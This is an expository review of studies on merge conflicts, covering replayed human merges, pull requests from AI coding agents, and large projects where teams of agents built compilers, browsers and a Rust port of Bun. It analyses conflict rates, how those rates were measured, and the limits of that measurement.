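In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested a CRDT as the shared workspace for up to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent outlined a program with placeholders, other agents each claimed a placeholder and filled it in, and another evaluated the result. They all worked in one document and saw each other's edits almost immediately, so none of them was stuck with an outdated version. The six tasks were small web interfaces, such as a noughts-and-crosses game and a registration form. Pugachev ran each task 50 times with agents in parallel and 50 times sequentially, for a total of 600 runs.

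The copies converged in every run, and nobody had to resolve a merge by hand. Parallel work ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower, depending on the task, and was 13% slower overall, partly because parallel agents wrote much more code on some tasks.

Code that converged could still fail to compile. Programs written in parallel averaged 0.6 to 4.0 compiler errors per 1,000 characters, depending on the task. Programs written sequentially averaged 3.3 to 5.9 and had higher error rates on five of the six tasks. Combining parallel work therefore can't explain all the errors, and counting them does not measure semantic conflicts.

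Pugachev gives a preliminary rate of 5–10% for semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often parallel agents produce them. The rate comes from inspecting 60 of the 600 runs by hand, so it would be three to six runs. It also doesn't fit the paper's rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, because an overall rate cannot be lower than the rate in every group. The figures would fit if 20% and 80% were shares of all the conflicts found, but the paper presents them as the variation between tasks. Half of the 600 runs were also sequential, so a rate across all runs would differ from a rate for parallel work.

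The size of the programs is uncertain too. Pugachev describes the tasks as under 100 lines, but the programs averaged between about 11,500 and 53,000 characters, which is normally several hundred lines or more. Either way, the programs are far smaller than most projects on which teams run parallel agents.

The way agents claimed placeholders shows how easily they can break a rule that only one agent may work on each. An agent wrote its name next to a placeholder, waited 50 milliseconds, and started work if its name was still there. If two agents claimed the same placeholder, all copies would eventually settle on the same name. Pugachev proves that at most one agent can succeed, assuming the copies have converged by the end of the wait. However, the paper reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 200 milliseconds. An agent can therefore check too early, see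 its own name, and start work that another agent has also started.

### Transactions for agents

Several research groups in 2026 took the opposite approach and tried to coordinate agents the way databases coordinate transactions. *Position* (2026), which argues that multi-agent systems should make this a priority, defines an agent as isolated when its work proceeds as if it were the only agent in the system. It notes that agents, unlike ordinary transactions, take a long time to think, communicate in natural language, and don't follow specifications perfectly.

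Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a case of write skew between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. A faulty update had left some services running a bad software image. One agent had to find and repair them all. The other had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that would later receive a little live traffic, for a service called geo. The events ran in this order:

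1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the bad image, including geo.
2. The canary agent reads which image geo is running, which is still the bad one.
3. The canary agent creates a canary with that image.
4. The repair agent fixes the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, and the canary was left with the bad image. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up with the good image. Giving the agents separate services to edit would not have helped, because the repair agent already changed only existing services and the canary agent only created a new one. Each had read something that the other then changed.

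Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks that conflict in ways like this and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that doing the tasks one at a time could have produced. They designed every pair to conflict, so this measures how well agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts occur.

The two classical remedies fixed most of the errors but left little or no speed advantage from working in parallel. With locks, an agent holds everything it has read until it finishes, which can take minutes. Agents also read widely, and they blocked each other in a deadlock an average of 0.81 times per run. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. The other remedy lets agents work freely but makes an agent start again if something it read has changed. This was slower than running them in sequence and used 1.83 times as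 many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

CoAgent relies on the agents to repair their own work. It sets an order among them at the start but lets them all run at once. When an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its plan is affected and redoes only what depends on the old value. If writes happen in the wrong order, the system undoes them and reapplies them in the right one. An irreversible action, such as a payment, waits until every earlier agent has finished. In the canary case, CoAgent notified the canary agent that geo's image had changed, and the agent corrected one setting. The run took 33 seconds, compared with 50 seconds when the agents worked in sequence. Over all ten pairs, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as sequential work and used 1.15 times as many tokens.

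Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable if agents judge the notices correctly. An agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 runs. Serializability also helps only if each agent would have done its task correctly alone. An agent that wrote the bulk price update after another had added the cache would see the cache in the code, but would still have to realise that the cache needed clearing.

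All such systems must track what each agent has read, which is hard. CoAgent makes agents act only through tools that declare what they read and write. Another system, S-Bus, tried to infer agents' reads from their network traffic, but Lyu and colleagues point out that it missed 74% of them in a coding workload.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code. In its example of write skew, one agent sees that nothing uses a definition called providing_args and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds code that uses it. The agents edit different files, so Git merges their changes cleanly. Mraz and colleagues propose recording a footprint for each task, meaning everything the task reads and writes in files, databases, outside services and the agent's own working context. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or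 writes, and the system must then put them in order.

They have not built such a system, but they tested how much the right ordering helps. On a real task from Django, removing the providing_args argument, agents working in sequence made no errors. A plan that ran some steps in parallel and ordered only the obvious dependencies took about 40% less time, but agents overwrote each other's edits and relied on code that others had removed. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model to add the dependencies it had missed. The new plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence. These are averages of five runs on one task, and the planning model identified the missing dependencies only after the first plan had failed.

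Mraz and colleagues leave open how finely a system should record what an agent reads. If it records whole files, it will report many conflicts between tasks that don't affect each other, and agents will wait unnecessarily. Recording single functions, or what each function guarantees to its callers, would avoid some of this, but somebody would then have to identify those guarantees. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which agents work through code, also lists transactions on shared program state among the field's open problems.

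## How often merges by human developers failed to build or pass tests

Before AI agents wrote much code, researchers had measured how often people's parallel changes break each other. They usually did this by replaying old merges. Git records the two commits that each merge joined, so a researcher can repeat the merge years later, build the result and run its tests.

Researchers have to repeat each merge because Git's history doesn't show whether it originally stopped at a conflict. *Predicting Merge Conflicts in Collaborative Software Development* (2019) describes the first half of the procedure, which is enough to count textual conflicts. A program finds commits with two parents, checks out the first parent, merges the second into it, and searches Git's output for the message that the automatic merge failed. Counting semantic conflicts takes much more work, because each clean merge has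 to build on a modern machine and the project needs useful tests.

The merges in these studies date back as far as 2002, and almost all of them predate coding agents, which makes them useful as a baseline. That baseline is hard to interpret, however, because the published failure rates range from about 0.1% to over 30%.

### Two early studies and a misplaced percentage

*Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) replayed merges from nine open-source projects. Only three had a substantial test suite that the researchers could run: Git, the Perl 5 programming language, and the storage system Voldemort.

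| Project | Merges | Textual conflicts | Build failures | Test failures | Failures as a share of clean merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 2 | 53 | 4.8% |
| Perl 5 | 185 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 33.9% |
| Voldemort | 147 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 16.4% |
| Total | 1,694 | 266 | 24 | 109 | 9.3% |

Of the 1,428 clean merges, 133 (9.3%) failed to build or failed a test. The paper's text mistakenly says that 33% of clean merges failed. That figure comes from dividing the 133 failures, which are semantic conflicts, by all 399 conflicts, of which the other 266 were textual. The same mistake appears in an earlier version of the study, *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), and at least one later paper repeats it. Schesch and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Brun study, correctly cite the result as "over 9%".

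Even the 9.3% rate mostly reflects one project, Git, which supplied four-fifths of the clean merges. The unweighted average of the three projects' rates is 18%.

*Cassandra* (Kasi and Sarma, 2013) used a similar method on Perl, Voldemort, the data-processing system Storm and the CI server Jenkins. Kasi and Sarma merged each project's changes one after another into a copy of the main repository, then built and tested whatever merged cleanly. Their counts add up to 1,004 clean merges, of which 103 failed to build and 230 failed tests, or 33% in total. The earlier paper's mistaken figure happens to be the same, but this one is a share of clean merges. By project, the rate was 23% for Jenkins, 31% for Storm, 35% for Perl and 46% for Voldemort. Kasi and Sarma's own percentages are lower because they divide by all merges, including those that stopped at a textual conflict. The abstract of Kasi's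 dissertation, *Minimizing software conflicts through proactive detection of conflicts and task scheduling*, gives a range of 34% to 54% of all merges, which counts conflicts of every kind.

The two studies replayed the same 185 merges from Perl and counted similar numbers of failures, 58 and 60. For Voldemort, Brun and colleagues found a failure rate of 16% in the project's history up to February 2010, while Kasi and Sarma found 46% in merges from June 2009 to June 2012.

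### Failures that the merge did not cause

Neither study describes running the tests on the parents. For simplicity, Brun and colleagues assume that developers commit only when all their tests pass. If developers sometimes committed with failing tests, some of the counted failures may have come from one branch alone.

One unfixed failure can also make several merges fail their tests. Kasi and Sarma estimated that test failures in Perl lasted 30 days on average. If each merge in that time counted as a new failure, the total would reflect how slowly the project fixed test failures more than how often changes clashed. This could explain some of Voldemort's 133 test failures, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check.

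Brun and colleagues describe two cases in detail, and only one is clearly a semantic conflict. In that case, a Voldemort test passed on both branches but failed after the merge, because the merge had produced an invalid configuration file. In the other, the merged code referred to a type that didn't exist, and the developer fixed the problem eight minutes later by merging a third branch. If only the third branch had ever contained the type, one of the first two was probably broken before the merge.

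*Build Conflicts in The Wild* (Da Silva, Borba and Pires, 2022) examined 57,065 merges from 451 Java projects that used the CI service Travis CI. Of the merged versions, 4,252 (7.5%) failed to build, but only 65 merges, or about one in 880, had a confirmed build conflict. Most of the other failures came from the build environment, such as time limits and package servers that no longer responded. Others came from one of the versions being merged, or from edits that somebody made while merging.

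The researchers used scripts to match each build error to the changes in the two branches. If the compiler reported a missing name, for example, one branch had to have removed or renamed it and the other had to have added a use of it. When the scripts couldn't match an error, the researchers counted it as a build conflict only if both parents had built and the published merge contained only the parents' changes. They settled the remaining cases by hand.

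The resulting rate of 0.11% covers only published merges and is probably much lower than the rate at which build conflicts arose. If a developer merged, saw the build fail and repaired it before sharing the result, Travis had no broken build to record. Da Silva and colleagues believe developers handled most build conflicts this way, though their evidence is indirect. Replaying the original merges would reveal these conflicts. They also left out test failures.

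Shen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts*, replayed merges from 35 Java projects. They skipped any merge where either parent version failed to compile, and counted a test failure only if both parents had passed their own tests. Building the merged versions revealed 21 build conflicts in seven projects, and running the tests revealed one behavioural conflict. Three more merges failed tests, but the researchers left them out because they couldn't work out how the failures were related to the merge. They don't say how many merges they replayed, so we can't calculate a rate from their counts.

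The one behavioural conflict was mild. In a template library called Pebble, one branch changed which type of error a function throws, and the other added tests that checked for the old type. The merged program may have done what the first developer wanted, with only the tests out of date. In a master's thesis on the same subject, da Silva also found that developers had added or updated some of the failing tests during the parallel work. So a failed test after a merge shows that two changes conflict, but not that users would have noticed a problem.

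The best large estimate comes from Schesch and colleagues, because they required both parents of each merge to pass their tests. Of 21,860 merges that changed Java code, 72% had at least one parent that failed or timed out, which left 6,045 merges from 1,120 projects. They ran a failing test suite up to five times and accepted any pass, so that unreliable tests would not count as conflicts.

With Git's default settings, 2,905 of these merges were clean, and 157 of those (5.4%) failed to build or pass the tests. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the 157 include some merges in which Git reported a conflict in one place and silently made a mistake in another. Schesch and colleagues inspected hundreds of merges by hand and found that whenever a merged version failed its tests, the merge was the cause. They also cite an industrial case study in which only 1% of clean merges were incorrect.

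### What breaks a build

Da Silva and colleagues found 239 separate build conflicts in their 65 merges, since one merge can break in several ways. They sorted the conflicts by cause:

| Cause | Conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing name | 157 (66%) | One branch renames a method and the other adds a call to it |
| Changed parameters | 26 (11%) | One branch adds a parameter to a method and the other adds a call without it |
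| Broken project rule | 22 (9%) | One branch changes the required licence header and the other adds files with the old one |
| Mismatched types | 17 (7%) | One branch upgrades a library, and a method that the other branch calls now returns a different type |
| Missing method | 12 (5%) | One branch adds a method to an interface and the other adds a class that must implement it |
| Duplicate declaration | 5 (2%) | Both branches add the same method in different places |

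In most of these cases, one branch changes a definition and the other adds code that relies on the old version. The missing names were usually class names. References to a class break whenever one branch moves, renames or deletes a file that another branch has started to use. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern. Of the 100 build conflicts they examined, 91 came from a broken link between a definition and its use.

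The library upgrade and licence header examples show that these failures can occur even when developers avoid each other's files. A developer who upgrades a library may change only a version number, and a developer who adds a file has no particular reason to reread the project's rule about headers.

In every case of duplicate declarations, the two methods were identical. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that someone had copied code from one branch to another instead of merging. Git accepted both copies because they were in different places.

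Only 21 of the 100 conflicts in Shen and colleagues' sample came from clean merges. They found the other 79, including 74 in the search engine Elasticsearch, by studying merges that had stopped at a textual conflict and working out what else would have gone wrong. A merge can't be built until its textual conflicts are resolved, so a textual conflict in one file can hide a build conflict in another. The rates above exclude such cases.

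Most build conflicts are easy to repair once somebody understands them. Shen and colleagues report that developers resolved 95 of the 100 by keeping both branches' work and adding a further edit, usually similar to one that a branch had already made elsewhere. For instance, if a developer had renamed a method and updated ten calls to it, the merged version needed the same update to an eleventh.

Fixing a merge's compiler errors does not always make the merged code work. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (Towqir, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real project, Hazelcast. One branch renames the class TypeSerializerConfig to SerializerConfig, and the matching entry in configuration files from "type-serializer" to "serializer". The other branch adds code that uses the old class and looks for the old entry. A tool that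 corrects only the class name removes the compiler error, but the new code still looks for the entry under its old name, so the build conflict becomes a behavioural one. Towqir and colleagues built a tool that copies how developers adapted other code to the same change, and falls back on fixed rules when it finds no such example. It correctly resolved 34 of 88 real build conflicts.

### How much worse a silent failure is

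A merge tool could avoid silent failures entirely by reporting a conflict every time, but it would then be useless. Schesch and colleagues express the trade-off with a cost factor, k, which is the average cost of an incorrect merge divided by the average cost of resolving a reported conflict. If k is 5, a silent failure costs a developer as much time as five reported conflicts. Correct merges count as free. For N merges, of which U stop at a conflict and I are incorrect, the share of effort that a tool saves compared with merging everything by hand is

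1 − (U + kI) / N.

They used this to compare Git with tools that use more information about the code. Spork merges the syntax trees of Java programs instead of their lines. IntelliMerge builds a graph of classes and methods and tries to detect renames. IVn, which the researchers wrote, runs Git's merge and then resolves conflicts over import statements and version numbers.

| Tool | Correct | Conflict reported | Incorrect | Incorrect share of clean merges | Saves effort if k is below |
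|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 2,748 | 3,078 | 157 | 5.4% | 18.5 |
| IVn | 3,011 | 2,803 | 169 | 5.3% | 18.8 |
| Spork | 3,260 | 2,080 | 643 | 16.5% | 6.1 |
| IntelliMerge | 1,434 | 1,582 | 2,967 | 67.4% | 1.5 |

The last column follows from the one before it. A tool saves effort as long as k is smaller than its number of clean merges per incorrect merge, which for Git is 2,905 divided by 157, or about 18.5.

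Spork reported the fewest conflicts, 998 fewer than Git. But it produced only 512 more correct merges than Git, along with 486 more silent failures, so it beats Git only if k is below about 2. If k is 10, using Spork is worse than resolving every merge by hand. Some of its failures were plain bugs, such as leaving out the body of a method, so they don't show that merging syntax trees is a bad idea. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that resolves textual conflicts automatically, so evaluating one requires counting its incorrect merges as well as the conflicts it removes.

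Schesch and colleagues did not measure k. The nearest evidence is in Kasi and Sarma's data on how long problems stayed in a repository:

| Project | Median days, textual conflict | Median days, test failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perl | 10 | 14 |
| Storm | 2 | 3 |
| Jenkins | 4 | 2 |
| Voldemort | 4 | 4 |

If these days reflected effort, k would be close to 1.

 

But the figures measure elapsed days, not hours of work, and a problem can remain in a repository for two weeks because nobody has looked at it. They also cover only failures that a test caught. The incorrect merges that do the most harm are probably those that pass the tests and reach users.

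### What the replays leave out

The tests behind these rates covered only part of the code. In 100 projects that Schesch and colleagues chose at random, the tests ran 53% of the code on average, and less than 28% in a quarter of the projects. A project with thorough tests will therefore appear to have more semantic conflicts than one with poor tests, even if conflicts are equally common in both. Tools that generate extra tests for a merge are meant to catch conflicts that the existing tests miss.

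Accepting any pass in five runs can also miss real conflicts, because some cause failures only occasionally. Schesch and colleagues describe a merge in which one branch changed which object the code locks while removing a record, and the other added a clean-up step after the removal. An experimental tool that merges edits on adjacent lines combined the two changes but left the clean-up step outside the lock. The merged code compiled, but two threads running at once could interfere with each other. Git reported a conflict in the same place.

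The measured conflict rate also depends on the programming language. The three studies that checked the parent commits all used Java, whose compiler catches missing names that Python reports only when the code runs. A Python project with weak tests could therefore have as many conflicts as a Java project but a much lower measured rate.

Many merges also leave no commit with two parents on the main branch to replay. Some teams rebase, which rewrites a branch as if it had started from the latest version of the main branch, and others squash each pull request into a single ordinary commit. Schesch and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which only 13 of the 19 most popular Java projects on GitHub had any merges of Java files on their main branches. They recovered other merges from deleted branches, which GitHub keeps. Git reported conflicts in 62% of these, compared with 44% on main branches, but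 roughly 5% of the clean merges were incorrect in both groups.

Developers also prevent conflicts before they merge. Someone who hears that a colleague is about to rename a class can wait, use the new name from the start, or merge sooner. Brun and colleagues traced textual conflicts back through the history and found that 93% arose between branches that could have been merged cleanly at an earlier point after they diverged. Of the pairs of branches that could be merged cleanly, 20% later developed a textual conflict. The replays measure the problems that remained after developers had talked to each other and chosen when to merge, and agents working in separate worktrees may do neither.

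On the other hand, the two branches in each merge that Schesch and colleagues tested had typically changed 24 files and 823 lines in total, so merges of two small bug fixes should fail less often than 5.4% of the time. If the 5.4% rate did carry over, a team that made ten clean merges a day without testing the results would break its main branch about every two days. Replays of agents' own pull requests give a more direct estimate.

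## What happens to AI agents' changes in real projects

Two large studies from 2026 replayed merges of AI agents' pull requests and counted the textual conflicts Git reported, but neither built the merged code or ran its tests. Evidence about what happens after a clean merge comes mostly from people who ran large teams of agents on one project and described what broke. A separate study measured reverts at a company where output per developer doubled as AI use spread.

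### Conflicts with the main branch

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) used Git to merge 107,026 unmerged pull requests by five coding agents into their target branches, usually the project's main branch. Git reported a conflict in 29,609 cases, or 27.67%. At least half of these conflicts involved only one or two files. The requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by the five agents. Of these, 142,652 were unmerged, and the researchers left out those they could no longer process. They used the target branch's current state for open requests and its state at the time of closing for closed ones.

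This conflict rate covers only pull requests that projects had not merged. Ogenrwot and Businge left out the merged requests, which made up 85% of the dataset, because Git does not preserve a conflict once somebody has resolved it. A conflict can also result from rejection rather than cause it. If a project ignores a request because its tests fail, the main branch keeps changing, and a few months later the request may no longer merge cleanly. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 bug-fix requests, links failure to merge with failing tests, incomplete fixes and timing. Ogenrwot and Businge also cite a count in which conflicts explained only about 1% of rejections.

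The same selection makes it hard to compare products. Conflict rates ranged from 15% for GitHub's Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex. But in a smaller part of the dataset, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with over 80% of Codex's for most kinds of task. A sample of unmerged requests therefore includes more than half of Copilot's work but only the least successful part of Codex's.

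Larger changes conflicted more often. The rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around 2 lines, nearly 30% at 25 lines, and 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that teams should control the size of agents' changes. But twelve 2-line requests with a 10% risk each would produce 1.2 conflicts on average, while one 25-line request would produce 0.3. These figures therefore do not show that splitting work reduces the number of conflicts, though smaller requests may still be worthwhile if their conflicts are easier to resolve.

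In all these cases, the agent's request conflicted with changes already on the main branch, which either a person or an agent could have written. Measuring how often two agents conflict requires merging their requests with each other.

### Conflicts between two agents

Xu and colleagues did this for requests that were open at the same time. Ten very busy repositories account for 91% of all such pairs, so the researchers took only one pair from each of 747 repositories. They could replay 716 pairs:

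| Pair | Pairs replayed | Textual conflicts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requests from the same agent product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 17–23% |
| Requests from different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33–51% |

The two rows come from different sets of repositories, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents from different companies work together badly. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, the same researchers compared the two kinds of pair in 60 repositories that had both, where 17 same-product pairs and 26 mixed pairs conflicted. If the kind of pair made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time. Which products were in the mixed pairs also explains much of the original gap, because those products' same-product conflict rates alone would predict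 a 37.4% conflict rate for the mixed pairs. The researchers no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts. Mixed pairs were only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs, so the same-product rate matters more in practice.

Some of these conflicts are between one agent's edits and other people's changes to the main branch. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's version of the main branch and agent B from Friday's. Their nearest common commit is Monday's, so Git counts everything that landed during the week as part of B's side. If somebody rewrote a file on Wednesday that A also edited, merging A with B produces a conflict, even though B never touched the file. This probably explains many of the 79 conflicts, out of 167, in which the two requests had edited none of the same files. Excluding the 48 of these that disappeared when the requests were rebuilt from a common starting point lowers the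 conflict rate for the whole sample from 23% to 17%, and excluding all 79 lowers it to 12%.

Direct collisions are probably even rarer among all overlapping requests. In a larger set of 577,045 pairs, only 7.4% edited any of the same files, and a third of those shared only files such as documentation and configuration.

Competing edits to the same part of a file made up 58% of the conflicts Git reported between two agents' changes. In another 27%, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, and in 15% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Of the affected files, 84% were source code.

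Somebody has to resolve such conflicts before a project can merge both requests. The researchers replayed 5,936 pairs of merged requests that had edited the same source file, and 21% of the pairs conflicted. They then compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the projects' final code. The final code matched the later request's version in 50% of cases and the earlier one's in 28%. In 24%, it matched neither version nor the two joined together, so it was new code that neither agent had tested.

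### Are these rates a lower bound?

Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound on the friction between agents' requests, because the rates exclude build and behavioural conflicts. This is correct for all kinds of conflict combined, since counting more kinds can only raise the total. But the rates are not a lower bound on semantic conflicts, which occur only after clean merges. The 19.8% of same-product pairs with textual conflicts therefore cannot count as semantic conflicts, and anywhere from none to all of the other 80.2% could be broken.

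Even as a bound on all conflicts, the figure needs careful interpretation because it includes conflicts caused by out-of-date branches, harmless conflicts where both edits could be kept, and requests that nobody needed to combine. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that projects merged 71% of the 33,596 requests from which the pairs came. If the two outcomes in a pair were independent, both requests would have been merged in only about half of the pairs.

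Textual conflicts don't reliably predict semantic ones either. Among the three projects that Brun and colleagues tested, Perl had the lowest rate of textual conflicts but the highest failure rate among clean merges. Three projects are a small sample, but they give no reason to expect the two rates to rise and fall together.

How a project arranges its code may help explain this. In *Why Merge Conflicts became the new Agentic Bottleneck*, Tornhill argues that recurring conflicts are often a sign of poor structure, in which unrelated tasks all require edits to the same function. Tornhill recommends dividing the code so that separate features are in separate places. This should reduce textual conflicts, but it will reduce semantic conflicts only if the features stop depending on each other. If they still depend on each other from different files, Git is less likely to report the problem. The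 price cache and the bulk update, for example, merged cleanly because they were in separate functions.

Git can also miss duplicate work. The follow-up study found 6,945 overlapping pairs with nearly identical titles, and 80% of those pairs shared no edited files. Similar titles do not prove that the tasks were the same. But if two agents build the same feature in different files, Git will usually merge both without a conflict, and customers may, for example, get a discount twice.

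A direct estimate would require building and testing pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time, and testing each request alone. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) comes close because it runs the code that results from queues of interacting pull requests. However, it scores how well agents choose which requests to merge and in what order, not how often ordinary pairs fail. Xia and colleagues tested patches alone and together, but they had agents write new patches for past Django tasks.

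### Three large teams of agents

Published accounts describe three projects in which many agents built one program. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases* describe how agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wrote a web browser. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains how agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust.

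| Project | Agents at once | Duration | How the agents combined their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Carlini) | 16 | two weeks | Each merged the others' changes into its own copy, then sent the result to a shared repository |
| Web browser (Lin) | several hundred | one week | Each worked in its own copy and sent changes to one shared branch |
| Bun in Rust (Sumner) | about 64 | 11 days | Groups of 16 shared a worktree and committed individual files |

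All three authors work for companies that sell coding agents, and none gives a rate of semantic conflicts. Their accounts are still useful because they describe failures that appeared after merging.

In Carlini's C compiler project, an agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, which stopped two agents from taking the same one. Textual conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini then set up continuous integration and enforced it more strictly, so that new commits could not break existing code. In his post, he still cites frequent breakage as a sign that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. He does not report how many of these failures came from two parallel changes and how many from one agent breaking code that was already there.

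The agents could also save time by running only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had its own random sample, which it ran every time. Suppose only one test can detect a certain fault. An agent that runs 10% of the tests has a 10% chance of catching the fault before sharing its change. With 16 independent samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one agent runs that test, but probably only after the faulty change has reached the others. With 1% samples, the chance that at least one of the 16 agents runs it is only 15%.

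The system for claiming tasks stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini then had each agent compile a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files in that agent's selection, so different agents could work on different bugs. Eventually the compiler could handle every file, but some pairs of files worked separately and failed together. Finding those pairs required a further search through combinations of files. The parts being combined here were compiled files rather than code changes, but testing them individually missed the failure in the same way.

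**The web browser.** Lin's first design used a shared task file with locks. Agents failed to release the locks, and 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. In the later design, planning agents divided up the work and passed it to worker agents, which did not communicate with each other. Lin also tried an "integrator" agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

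Requiring every commit to be completely correct did not work either, because a small error such as a typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin therefore allowed some errors into the shared code and relied on other agents to fix them. In a later run, the code broke badly during a reorganisation, and the agents got it working again within a few days.

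Checking every commit was impractical. At the peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, about 167 more would arrive during a ten-minute test run. Lin suggests that an agent should regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it before release.

Lin says that the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figure. The examples are visible errors, such as a changed interface, which agents can find and fix. A stale price produces no error message, so fixing the visible errors in a snapshot would not remove it. The browser was a research project that Cursor did not intend for outside use, so few users were likely to report such problems.

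The agents translating Bun into Rust began interfering with each other about two minutes into the full translation. They shared one working directory, and one agent ran a Git command that sets aside uncommitted edits, including those of other agents. Another command brought the edits back, and a third discarded uncommitted work. Sumner did not have enough disk space to give every agent its own worktree, so the agents were told not to use those commands. Sumner later divided the agents among four worktrees to speed up the work.

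Two reviewing agents checked each piece of translated code before it was committed. They saw only the edited lines and were told to look for faults. They found real bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But when the translation was complete, Sumner writes, "absolutely none of it worked yet." Once the agents had resolved circular dependencies between the program's parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

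These 16,000 errors show that two reviews of every edit could not establish that the whole program would compile. They are not evidence of 16,000 semantic conflicts, though, because the agents had not been allowed to run the compiler and nobody had shown that any file worked alone.

To fix the errors, the agents ran the compiler once for each part of the program, saved the list of errors and divided it among themselves. Once the program could run, they worked through the failing tests in a similar way. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first CI run. Sumner merged the new version only after the full test suite, which makes over a million checks on each operating system, passed on all six platforms.

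Sumner's team has since found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One came from a placeholder value of 64 that an agent had set for a later stage to replace. The placeholder stayed in, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached that limit.

Unlike most parallel work, the port started with a program that already defined the correct behaviour. The old program's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could also check the new version. Agents adding features to a product don't have a finished copy to compare with.

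### Twice the output, but no larger share of reverts

These projects were unusual, but a study of an ordinary software company is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of requests as AI-authored. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09, and they cannot narrow this range with their data.

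The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers also submitted more reverts, which are requests that undo an earlier change. But the researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, while requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. Across the company, the share of requests that were reverts fell slightly.

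If semantic conflicts had been a common cause of reverts, this share would probably have risen. The company's total number of requests grew 3.1-fold. If requests stayed open for as long as before and were spread over the same repositories, each would have overlapped with about three times as many others. If the failure rate per pair also stayed constant and failures were rare, the share of requests involved in a failure would have roughly tripled. The real increase in overlap was probably smaller, because the number of repositories also roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026.

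This is only weak evidence that semantic conflicts were rare. If they had caused one revert in 50, tripling their rate would have added only 4% to the number of reverts, which could easily go unnoticed among other changes. The study also does not record whether developers ran several agents at once.

Counting reverts misses many semantic conflicts because developers often have no reason to undo either change. They usually keep both and add another edit to make them work together, as Shen and colleagues found for build conflicts. That edit would appear in the company's records as an ordinary pull request or part of one.

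He et al. looked for follow-up fixes. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But when two people's changes clash, the other person may make the fix, or the fix may be needed in a different repository, and this comparison would miss both cases. The researchers also had no data on which files each pull request changed, so they could not connect a fix to the code it repaired. They estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but they cannot tell whether the additional fixes were for old defects or new ones.

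AI-authored requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning that developers less often used AI-labelled requests to undo changes. This does not show that AI-authored changes were less likely to be undone.

He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and problems with maintainability. A revert happens only after somebody has noticed a failure and traced it to a change. Even somebody who traced the stale price to the cache and the bulk update would probably add one line to clear the cache rather than revert either change.

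## Testing the same agent patches alone and together

Reverts and follow-up fixes are only indirect evidence of semantic conflicts. In September 2026, Xia and colleagues measured interference directly with STALE, a benchmark that tests patches alone and together. The name refers to the out-of-date information an agent relies on when it is still writing code for the old version of a function that another agent has changed.

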